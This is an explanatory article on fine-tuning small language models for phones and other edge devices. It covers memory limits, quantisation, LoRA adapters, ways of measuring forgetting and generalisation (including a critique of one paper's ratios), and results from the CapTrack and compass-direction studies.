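# Specialisation and generalisation in small language models on edge devices

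## Compact models, edge devices and fine-tuning

A compact language model is small enough to run on an edge device, such as a phone, laptop, single-board computer or embedded system, without sending the user's text to a server. Developers often fine-tune such a model by taking one already trained on general text and training it further on examples of one task, such as answering a shop's customers. A model with 1 or 3 billion parameters can then rival much larger ones at that task, but the extra training may weaken its other abilities. If it does, a server can run a general model alongside the specialised one, but a phone may not have enough memory for both.

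### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a compact model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model computes the probabilities through a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and the 1.5B in the name means there are 1.5 billion of them. In this model, they are arranged in a stack of 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's numbers separately.

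Pre-training is the first, general stage of training. It starts from random weights and a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

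### What fits on an edge device

A device keeps the model's file in flash, its large but slow permanent storage. To run the model, it normally copies the weights into DRAM, the faster and much scarcer working memory. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on language models for phones, gives the space the weights need as b/8 × N bytes, where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore needs 6 GB at 16 bits, the precision developers usually train at, and 1.5 GB at 4 bits.

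Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the quantising program splits the weights into small groups (of 32, in *MobileMoE*) and gives each group its own scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.30, the sixteen levels are 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.12. The scales also take up space, so real 4-bit files are a few per cent larger than the formula gives. Rounding can reduce accuracy, so Chen and colleagues run a final stage of training with the rounding switched on to let the weights adjust to it.

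How much DRAM an app may use is less settled. Chen and colleagues design for a ceiling of roughly 5 GB on current smartphones. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), written by an engineer, says that an app on a phone with 8 GB can rely on only about 2 GB, and that the system ends up killing an app that takes too much. Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, who both worked on *MobileMoE*, had also given a lower figure in an earlier overview of the field. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*, which summarises that overview, puts the free memory at "often under 4GB" after the operating system has taken its share.

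Some of the spread comes from the difference between the memory a system allows at best and the memory an app can count on. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a developer measured a limit of about 6 GB per app on an iPhone with 8 GB and on another with 12 GB, even with the setting for requesting more memory turned on. Google's Gemma 4 took 4.4 GB of that, and the developer had to shrink a buffer to fit the rest. In *iPadOS 26.4+ significantly reduced per-app memory limit from 6GB to 3GB*, another developer reported that a system update had halved the limit on an 8 GB iPad. These are single reports, but Apple does tell developers who use the setting to make sure their app still works without the extra memory.

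The disagreement makes a large difference to the size of model that fits. At 4 bits per weight, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, can have at most 10 billion parameters in a 5 GB budget and 4 billion in a 2 GB budget, with no memory left over in either case. The 3-billion-parameter model fits both budgets at 4 bits, though with only half a gigabyte to spare in the smaller one, and fits neither at 16 bits. People use the word "compact" about as loosely. *Sometimes painful but promising* (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025) applies it to models under about 10 billion parameters, and a model near that limit would fill the 5 GB budget even at 4 bits.

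Developers also cannot rely on waiting for phones with more memory. Chen and colleagues note that memory grew over several years, from 8 GB on Samsung's Galaxy S21 to 12 GB on the S25. But Holt (2026) reported in *Google's Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have less RAM* that Google launched phones in August 2026 that had less memory than their predecessors and cost more. Radochia (2026) gives 12 GB for the base versions in *The Pixel 11 Pro is setting a dangerous precedent for Android upgrades*. The market-research firm IDC reported in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) that the cost of DRAM and flash had risen by more than 300% in a year, and it expects prices to keep rising until at least 2028.

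Besides the weights, a device's memory must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model need not recompute them as it generates text. The cache grows with the length of the text. At 16 bits per number, the cache for Qwen 2.5 1.5B takes about 59 MB after 2,048 tokens and about 940 MB at the model's full context length of 32,768 tokens, which is more than the 750 MB its weights take at 4 bits.

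Bandwidth, the rate at which DRAM can deliver data, limits how fast a model can generate text. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference in the Shadows* that generating a token normally requires reading all the model's weights, so the processor spends its time waiting for memory. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance puts bandwidth at 50–90 GB per second for mobile devices and 2–3 TB per second for data-centre chips. At 60 GB per second, the 3-billion-parameter model can produce at most 10 tokens a second at 16 bits and 40 at 4 bits, so quantisation increases speed as well as saving memory.

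Real devices stay below such ceilings, partly because they get hot. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at 4 bits, on four devices, generating twenty long answers in a row on each. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens a second and had slowed to 24 by the end. The twenty answers, of 819 tokens each, used 5% of its battery. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled near 10 tokens a second. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, ran the model on an add-on accelerator at a steady 6.9 tokens a second and under 2 watts. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds. The experiment covered one unit of each device, and each ran different software, so the results apply to whole set-ups and are weak evidence of which chip is better.

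Running a language model also slows down other apps on the device. Xin and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a OnePlus 13 phone while someone swiped through each of 25 popular apps. The rate of visible stutter rose by 153%, while the model slowed by less than 2%, because the phone's hardware gives priority to the model's memory traffic. This is a reason to keep models small even on phones that could fit a larger one.

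### Why anyone specialises a small model

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance gives four reasons to run a language model locally, even though a server looks easier. A round trip to a server adds hundreds of milliseconds. Text that never leaves the phone cannot leak from a server. The developer pays no server bill, and the feature works without a connection. The Alliance acknowledges that hard reasoning and long conversations are still better suited to the cloud, while formatting, short questions and summaries can increasingly be handled on the device.

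An app that sorts support requests needs a model that sorts them accurately, and its developer may not care what else the model can do. Fine-tuning devotes a small model's limited capacity to that task. It can also shorten the prompt, since a model that has learned a task from examples no longer needs them in the prompt. The iPhone that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested read prompts at about 600 tokens a second on average, so a thousand tokens of instructions and examples would delay the first word by more than a second and a half, unless the app had processed them in advance.

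A specialised model's other abilities still matter in some cases. A phone user may later want the same model to translate, and customers sometimes ask even a support model unexpected questions.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and experts

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input x and a desired output y. In one of the examples that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give, x is a question in English and y is the database query that answers it. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

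Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the sum, over all the tokens of all the desired outputs, of the log-probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the input and the output so far. This is the loss from pre-training with the sign reversed, applied to a much smaller and narrower set of text. No other task appears in the sum. If a change to the weights improves database queries and ruins translation, the loss goes down all the same, and the training program keeps the change. One countermeasure is replay, which means mixing earlier or self-generated text into the fine-tuning examples so that damage to old abilities shows up in the loss.

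The base model is the model the developer starts from, even if it has already been fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each task needs its own complete copy of the model. At 4 bits per weight, ten specialised versions of the 3-billion-parameter model would fill 15 GB of flash, and each switch between them would load 1.5 GB into DRAM.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids the copies. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

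W₀ + BA, where B has size d × r and A has size r × k.

The developer chooses the rank r, which is a small number. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model. A constant scales the product BA. Together, the A and B matrices from all the layers that have them form an adapter.

The adapter has r(d + k) parameters, compared with d × k for the full matrix. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter model has 28 layers, each with four attention matrices of 3,072 × 3,072. Each matrix holds 9.4 million weights. With r = 16, its B and A together hold 16 × 6,144 = 98,304, about 1% as many. An adapter for all 112 attention matrices has 11 million parameters and takes 22 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Ten of these take 220 MB and share one copy of the base model. A program can also add BA to W₀ before running the model, so that the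 adapter doesn't slow it down, and subtract BA afterwards to switch tasks.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks the models were trained for. With DeBERTa XXL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA trained only 4.7 million parameters and averaged 91.3 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 91.1 for full fine-tuning.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the retention of old knowledge among LoRA's advantages because the original weights stay intact. Removing the adapter does restore the base model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, every input passes through W₀ + BA, including inputs unrelated to the new task, and the model may do worse on those than before. An app that keeps one adapter permanently switched on therefore gets no benefit from the intact weights.

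A device with several adapters needs a router, the component that selects which adapter handles each request. The router may be a fixed rule, such as always loading the translation adapter for the translation app, or a small model that selects an adapter based on the request.

Routers also work inside models. In a mixture of experts, as Chen and colleagues describe it, each layer replaces the usual single feed-forward block with several interchangeable ones, called experts. The layer's router scores every expert for each token and sends the token only through the few with the highest scores. Training sets the router's weights along with the rest of the model's, and usually nobody assigns subjects to experts beforehand.

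Such a model has two sizes, its active parameters and its total parameters. Suppose every token uses 1 billion shared parameters, and the router also picks two of eight experts, each with half a billion parameters across all layers. Each token then uses 2 billion of the model's 5 billion parameters. The model needs as much computation as a 2-billion-parameter model, but at 4 bits it takes up 2.5 GB of memory, because the next token may use any of the eight experts. On a device short of DRAM, this is worthwhile only if the extra experts improve the model enough to justify the memory they take up, or if the idle experts can be kept in flash. Meta set out to show the former with its MobileMoE models, while Apple has taken the latter approach, according to Counterpoint Research.

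### Forgetting, transfer and the generalisation gap

People often say that a fine-tuned model "generalises badly", which may mean that it has forgotten something, failed to transfer, or has a large generalisation gap. Forgetting is a fall in performance, compared with the base model, on something the base model could do. Transfer is an improvement on a task that the fine-tuning did not include, so failure to transfer means only a lack of improvement. The generalisation gap is the difference between the fine-tuned model's score on inputs like its training examples (in-domain) and its score on inputs unlike them (out-of-domain), so measuring it does not require the base model.

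Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model in three ways on questions about a bank's products. The in-domain test uses new questions about the bank. The out-of-domain test is half insurance questions and half school arithmetic. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Out-of-domain change from base | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
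| Base model | 40 | 70 | – | −30 |
| Version A | 90 | 76 | +6 | 14 |
| Version B | 90 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Version C | 60 | 60 | −10 | 0 |

Version A shows transfer, but it still has a gap of 14 points because it improved far more on the bank's questions than on the others. Version B's score outside its domain did not change, so it shows neither transfer nor forgetting, and its gap is the widest of the three. Version C shows forgetting and has the lowest scores of the three on both tests, but its gap is zero, so it would look like the best generaliser if judged by the gap alone.

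The base model has a gap of −30 because the bank test is harder for it than the other test, not because of specialisation. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model has specialised.

An average score can hide changes even when the base model is there for comparison. Version B's unchanged 70 could consist of insurance questions that rose from 60 to 75 and arithmetic that fell from 80 to 65. Only separate scores would reveal both the transfer and the forgetting. A lower score can also have more than one cause. If fine-tuning has taught the model to wrap every answer in two polite sentences, and the grading program looks for a bare number, the arithmetic score drops even if the model's arithmetic is no worse.

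## Measuring the gap: the "Fragile Mastery" ratios and the CapTrack tests

To measure what a model has lost through specialisation, a developer must first decide which scores to compare. *Fragile Mastery* (Jha and Paudel, 2025) proposes three ratios for comparing a specialised model's scores inside and outside its domain on edge devices.

### One chatbot and three ratios

The main example in *Fragile Mastery* is a healthcare chatbot on a Raspberry Pi 4. It has 10.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and Jha and Paudel report fine-tuning it on 50,000 medical dialogues. Its F1 score was 0.95 on diagnostic questions, such as one about the symptoms of pneumonia, and 0.40 on questions outside medicine, such as one about the day's weather. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives),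 and a perfect score is 1. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, was 15 on medical text and 85 elsewhere, corresponding to losses of 2.7 and 4.4.

Call the in-domain score I and the out-of-domain score O, and let r = O/I. The three ratios are then as follows.

| Measure | Formula | In terms of r | Chatbot (I = 0.95, O = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | (I − O)/I | 1 − r | 0.579 |
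| Cross-domain transfer ratio | O/I | r | 0.421 |
| Domain specialisation index | I/O | 1/r | 2.375 |

This generalisation gap is a fraction of the in-domain score, not the difference in points, which would be 0.55 here. Readers can work out all three values from any one of them, so a table that lists all three for one pair of scores gives no more information than a table that lists one.

The ratios in *Fragile Mastery* look more independent than they are because the out-of-domain score changes from one to the next. For the chatbot's specialisation index, Jha and Paudel divide its in-domain score of 0.95 by the average of three out-of-domain scores (0.40, 0.45 and 0.50) to get 2.11. For a finance model that scores 0.90 in its own domain, they give a gap and a transfer ratio of 0.667 each. The two would add up to 1 if they used the same pair of scores, but the gap uses an average out-of-domain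 score of 0.30, while the transfer ratio uses the model's score of 0.60 on legal questions. Several out-of-domain scores are more informative than one, but a developer can list them without computing ratios.

The name "transfer ratio" is also misleading, because the ratio does not show that fine-tuning improved anything outside the domain. The finance model's 0.60 on legal questions may come entirely from pre-training, and fine-tuning may even have lowered it.

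The ratios can't show whether fine-tuning made the chatbot forget anything, because none of them uses the base model's score. If the base model had also scored 0.40 on the outside questions, the chatbot would have forgotten nothing. If the base model had scored 0.80, fine-tuning would have halved its score. The ratio r is 0.42 in both cases. Jha and Paudel give no score for the base model, yet they blame the result on fine-tuning overwriting general knowledge. Two of their outside questions are about today's weather and the way to the nearest hospital, which a model running on a Raspberry Pi with no forecast and no map cannot answer correctly, however it was trained.

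"Fragile Mastery" also calls the chatbot extremely fragile because its 58% gap exceeds the 12–29% fall in general F1 that the paper cites from earlier work. Fine-tuning caused that fall, whereas the gap compares results on two different sets of questions, so the two percentages are not comparable.

### Comparing models at equal in-domain accuracy

A gap also depends on how good the model is in its own domain, a problem that image researchers had already tackled. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one classifier that gets 80% on a standard test and 75% on a test with different photographs, and another that gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new photographs, but its accuracy falls by 14 points while the first one's falls by 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fitted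 a curve, β, to the results of 78 ordinary models and used it to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A model's "effective robustness" is how far it lies above the curve, acc₂ − β(acc₁). If the curve predicted 66% for the first classifier and 78% for the second (invented figures), their effective robustness would be +9 and −2 points. Of the 204 models tested, it was mainly those trained on larger and more varied data that rose above the curve, and not all of those did. The method works best when the models share their training data. When they don't, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) recommends using several in-domain tests, because a single test can exaggerate the robustness of models trained on other data.

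Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, applied the same kind of control to fine-tuned language models. Their models, of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, learned to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. At many points during fine-tuning, the researchers measured the in-domain score and the scores on seven outside test sets. They subtracted from each outside score the value predicted from the in-domain score, then checked whether the remainders rose and fell together. The remainders did so for some pairs of test sets but moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in another model.

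One model in the experiment, OPT 30B, scored 96.1% in its domain, 86.0% on one outside test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Its transfer ratio is therefore 0.89 or 0.52, depending on which outside test the developer chooses. The experiment covers only one kind of task, but it is a good reason to distrust any gap based on a single outside test.

### GEM and its errors

To narrow the gap, Jha and Paudel propose the Generalized Edge Model, or GEM, with 80 million parameters. Its router, a small classifier with 7.4 million parameters, estimates how likely each token is to belong to each of eight domains. If the highest probability is above 0.7, the token goes to the part of the model for that domain. Otherwise, it takes a general path. In a sentence about a patient with a high temperature, the router gives "temperature" a probability of 0.85 for healthcare and sends it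 to the healthcare part. The highest probability for "has" is 0.62, so it takes the general path.

GEM saves computation by sorting tokens into 16 clusters and letting each token draw information only from others in its cluster. It stores different layers at 4, 6 or 8 bits, and its training includes terms meant to preserve earlier knowledge. Jha and Paudel report an F1 of 0.89 for GEM on general tasks, compared with 0.78 for MobileBERT and 0.81 for TinyLlama, two earlier compact models. They also report a generalisation gap of 0.10 and 43% less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

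There are too many errors in the paper for these results to carry much weight. Its first theorem puts a lower limit on the generalisation gap,

gap ≥ c × CR / √N,

where CR is the compression ratio (the model's original size divided by its compressed size), N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. If this were true, small and heavily compressed models would have to generalise badly. The proof assumes that the in-domain error is ε, which shrinks as N grows, and that compression multiplies the error outside the domain by CR. It then puts these errors into the formula for the gap, which was defined for F1 scores, and obtains

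(ε − CR × ε)/ε = 1 − CR.

The ε cancels, which also removes N. For a model compressed eightfold, the result is −7, but Jha and Paudel then set it approximately equal to c × CR / √N, which is positive. Even if the approximation held, it would not prove a lower limit. They add that "Blanchet et al." validated the result, but their reference leads to a different paper, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite, 2017), on limits to the errors that neural networks make on new examples.

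The memory figures are wrong too. Jha and Paudel calculate that quantising the chatbot from 32 to 4 bits shrinks it from 336 MB to 42 MB. But 10.5 million parameters at 4 bytes each take 42 MB before quantisation and 5.25 MB after. They multiplied by the compression factor of eight when they should have divided by it. They then put the chatbot's total at 300 MB, citing buffers and embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token), although embeddings are normally counted among a model's parameters.

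"Fragile Mastery" correctly adds up GEM's weights to 55 MB, then writes "+ overhead = 1800 MB" without explaining the other 1,745 MB. At 4 bits per weight, 1,800 MB would hold a model with 3.6 billion parameters, 45 times as many as GEM has. A developer with that much memory would have little reason to choose an 80-million-parameter model.

The comparisons with other models are also unreliable. Jha and Paudel list TinyLlama at 100 million parameters, but Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who built the model, report 1.1 billion in *TinyLlama*. Jha and Paudel put MobileBERT's response time on a Pixel 4 phone at under 50 milliseconds, but Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured 62 in *MobileBERT*. Jha and Paudel also claim a 7% advantage over "GPT-4 Lite" and a 43% reduction in forgetting, but their results tables include neither a row for that model nor the before-and-after scores needed to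 calculate the reduction.

The paper's ratios are inconsistent. A gap of 0.10 means r = 0.90 and a specialisation index of 1.11, but Jha and Paudel give GEM an index of 1.5 to 2.1, which corresponds to gaps of 0.33 to 0.52. The gap and the index might come from different outside tests, but they don't explain the difference.

### Learning and retaining deltas

Subtracting the base model's scores gives a more useful pair of numbers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define

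learning delta = new-task accuracy after fine-tuning − new-task accuracy before,

retaining delta = prior accuracy after fine-tuning − prior accuracy before,

where prior accuracy is the average over a set of tests of things the base model could already do. A negative retaining delta is forgetting, and a positive one is transfer.

In one run, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a compact model from Meta, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They measured prior accuracy on five other tests, in areas including mathematics, instruction following and safety. In another run, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions and measured prior ability in nine categories.

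| | New task, before → after | Learning delta | Prior accuracy, before → after | Retaining delta | r after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.70 → 45.02 | +4.32 | 43.36 → 19.36 | −24.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.93 → 68.57 | +34.64 | 61.88 → 60.48 | −1.40 | 0.88 |

The Llama model ends up with almost the same r as the healthcare chatbot, but here we know the base model scored 43.36 on the prior tests, so most of the final gap is due to forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler training settings avoided most of the loss. The Qwen model lost only 1.40 points, but it has a gap of 12% by the *Fragile Mastery* formula, almost entirely because it got much better at chemistry.

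Joshi and colleagues choose between runs by adding the two deltas, which gives −19.68 for the Llama run and +33.24 for the Qwen run. The sum gives equal weight to a point gained on the new task and a point lost on average elsewhere, which may not suit a particular app. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that developers who can set a limit on the loss pick the run with the largest gain among those that lose no more than, say, 2 points.

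The retaining delta is still an average. The Qwen model's loss of 1.40 points includes a 9-point fall in instruction following, from 73.26 to 64.23, and a rise of nearly 6 points in coding.

### What CapTrack tests

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests that distinguishes between such changes. Most earlier studies of forgetting looked mainly at whether a model still knew its facts. Thede and colleagues, several of whom work at the information company Thomson Reuters, define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change from the base model that makes the model's abilities, habits or reliability worse. Their tests cover three areas: what the model can do when prompted well, what it tends to do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions.

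| Group | Capability | What the tests look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Knowledge and skills | Facts, mathematics, programming |
| | Reasoning | Correct answers to hard problems, and sound steps |
| | Use of supplied text | Answers that the given passage supports |
| | Faithfulness | Claims with no basis in the source; common misconceptions |
| | Robustness | Reworded questions, a shift of topic, other languages |
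| Does by default | Willingness to answer | Responses to harmless, harmful and incomplete requests |
| | Scope | Points covered from a reference answer, and claims beyond it |
| | Style | Length, hedging, bullet points, tables, emojis |
| Carries out | Instruction following | Answers that meet every stated constraint |
| | Output format | Text that another program can parse |
| | Tool use | The right tool, with the right arguments |
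| | Conversation | Earlier instructions still obeyed in later turns |
| | Long inputs | Questions about very long texts |
| | Citation | Correct format and correct source |

The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. Of its 52 measures, 14 use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. The judge answers one narrow question at a time, such as whether a source supports a single claim, and a program adds up the verdicts. When Thede and colleagues repeated the grading with other judges, the measured changes typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points, far less than the larger effects they report.

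CapTrack expresses each change as a percentage of the base model's score. It classes a loss of up to 1% as none, 1–5% as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major and anything greater as catastrophic. The Llama 3.2 1B run in the previous table lost 55% of its prior accuracy, which is catastrophic on this scale, while the Qwen run's 2.3% loss is minor.

Percentages make very different measures comparable, but they exaggerate losses for models that start with low scores. A fall of 6 points counts as moderate for a model that began at 80 but catastrophic for one that began at 24. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low start, as when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model "improved" by 350% on a test of causal claims in medical texts.

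### How the CapTrack experiments worked

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). All seven had already been trained to follow instructions, so each fine-tuned model was compared with a finished assistant.

They trained each model on legal data and, separately, on medical data. The legal data covered case law, summaries and questions about documents. The medical data included flashcards, health advice and questions about cause and effect. General examples made up half of the 60,000 used for instruction fine-tuning and about 60% of the 126,000 used for preference training, so the specialised models still trained on ordinary chat, code and reasoning.

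Instruction fine-tuning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the base model, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers it by raising the preferred answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than the rejected answer's. Once the difference is large, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to gain from further changes. A third set of models had instruction fine-tuning first and DPO afterwards.

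With the same data amount and mixture, learning rate and batch size, instruction fine-tuning caused an average loss of 12.66%, and DPO 2.71%. Thede and colleagues suspect that the frozen copy of the model keeps DPO from making unnecessary changes. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores the model's own answers, on three mid-sized models with legal data. The average loss was around 4%, though the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format.

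### What the models lost

Changes in factual knowledge were a poor predictor of changes in other abilities. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed that loss.

Llama models also lost an average of 29.4% on other languages after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, and some models lost about 9% even with DPO. Performance fell more in mathematics and code than in factual recall. The models' ability to understand a supplied passage and stay faithful to it barely changed.

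The largest percentages came from default behaviour, and they differed greatly between families.

| Change after instruction fine-tuning on legal data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points covered in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

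Someone choosing a base model could reasonably prefer Qwen on this evidence, unless the app has to work in several languages. But the models' developers trained them in different and partly undisclosed ways, so the experiment cannot isolate what makes Qwen more stable.

Some of these losses might be welcome. A phone that generates 10 tokens a second finishes a short answer sooner, and few developers would want to use battery power on emojis. The results on incomplete requests are harder to interpret. Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens from a long prompt, which removed the question, and recorded how often the model still tried to respond. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% because it refused much more often. A helpful assistant would point out that the question was missing, but a user may well prefer a refusal to an invented answer. Covering fewer points in an answer is a loss in almost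 any app, and so is forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation, where Llama's score fell by 16.6%.

Most capabilities also changed fairly independently of each other. Two-thirds of the pairs had correlations weaker than 0.3, so a developer cannot test one capability and assume the others changed the same way. Joshi and colleagues chose the same training settings using three of their nine categories as they did using all nine, but their tests did not cover other languages, style or conversation.

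### Did specialisation cause the losses?

The models that forgot did not always improve much in their specialty. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and Gemma models improved by 3.2% and 1.2% on a set of legal tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not improve, and the largest Qwen got slightly worse. After medical training, the smallest Qwen lost 10.6% on a test of medical advice. CapTrack's losses are therefore a poor estimate of how much a model would forget if it gained a lot on one narrow task.

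To test whether the legal data caused the losses, Thede and colleagues trained the mid-sized models on the same amount of general instruction data instead. Some abilities held up better and others worse, with no overall advantage. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects. This is discouraging for replay, at least in the simple form of adding other people's general examples. Further training appears to be able to disturb a finished assistant whether or not the new data is specialised.

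Averaging the fine-tuned model with its base model reduced forgetting, as did training a low-rank LoRA adapter. Both methods limit the change to the weights, and with both the models also learned less about law. Raising the adapter's rank improved legal performance but increased forgetting, so developers had to choose a compromise between the two.

### Model size

Thede and colleagues compared small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 and 80 billion) models and found that, on most capabilities, forgetting did not consistently rise or fall with size. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models lost more, mainly because they named the wrong source.

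The detailed results are a little less reassuring for small models than the overall finding. Mathematics scores fell most in the small and medium models. The drop in the number of points covered, the refusals of incomplete requests and the loss of correct output format also occurred mainly in those two groups. Part of this may come from the use of percentages, since small models usually start from lower scores and the same loss in points is then a larger percentage drop. That bias should have made small models look worse on every capability, so it cannot explain why most capabilities showed no trend with size.

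The small and large groups also contain different model families. Both include a Qwen model, but the small group's other model is a Gemma and the large group's is a Llama. Since the families differ so much, a difference between small and large models may be due to the maker rather than the size. The largest Qwen is also large only in the memory it needs, because it is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters.

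CapTrack's main limitation for phones is that the smallest models it tested had 4 billion parameters, the most that fit in 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Its results give no reason to assume that a 4-billion-parameter model must forget more than a model 20 times its size, but they don't show what happens at 1 billion parameters or fewer, where a model has much less spare capacity.

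## Three one-task models: compass directions, shopping requests and customer support

Other researchers have fine-tuned smaller models, some with only 1 billion parameters, for much narrower tasks than the legal and medical work in CapTrack. Some of these researchers also tested their models on other tasks.

### Compass directions

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to answer questions about compass directions. For example, if you walk south along the east shore of a lake, the lake is to your west, but on the east shore of an island, the sea is to your east. The test has 5,760 questions built from six templates, which also cover a park, a road and walkers who turn round. The questions vary the directions, the person and the way of moving.

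Before fine-tuning, the model answered 4.38% of the questions correctly, worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. In 72% of its wrong answers, it repeated a direction from the question. After full fine-tuning on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%.

Each question gives a heading and a side, but the heading never affects the answer. The answer is the given side if the question is about the sea, and the opposite side if it is about the lake, the park or the road. A model can therefore get every question right by learning only when to copy the side and when to give its opposite.

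Andreakis and colleagues trained eleven versions of the model, leaving out different parts of the data, and the results fit this explanation. A version trained only on the basic lake question was nearly perfect on the other lake template and on the park and road questions. It scored 0% on both island templates, where it gave the opposite of the right answer. Versions that had never seen the word "unicycling" or "she" in training still scored 100% on questions containing them. But when they left north-east and south-west out of the training questions, accuracy on questions with those directions fell to 33%.

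They then built a larger training set with different people, verbs and places, such as a rover moving along the edge of an iceberg. Whenever the model failed on one of the test's templates, they added paraphrases of the wording that had caused the error. After 107,520 training examples, the penultimate version still made five mistakes, all on questions about unicycling beside a road. The final version scored 100%, as did Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen 3.5 models given the same training. OpenAI's much larger o1 had scored 92% in an earlier evaluation, but the small models had an advantage because the researchers had shaped the training data around this test.

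### What the compass models kept and what they failed to gain

The eleven versions were also tested on four benchmarks covering other subjects. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two options. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, usually with four options. StepGame questions describe how several objects lie relative to one another, and the model must work out the relation between two of them in several steps.

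| Test | Guessing | Base model | After compass training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 71.98% | 65.34–70.29% | −6.6 to −1.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 68.90% | 50.13–61.24% | −18.8 to −7.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 35.24% | 26.96–30.80% | −8.3 to −4.4 |
| StepGame | 11.1% | 14.17% | 12.73–14.85% | −1.4 to +0.7 |

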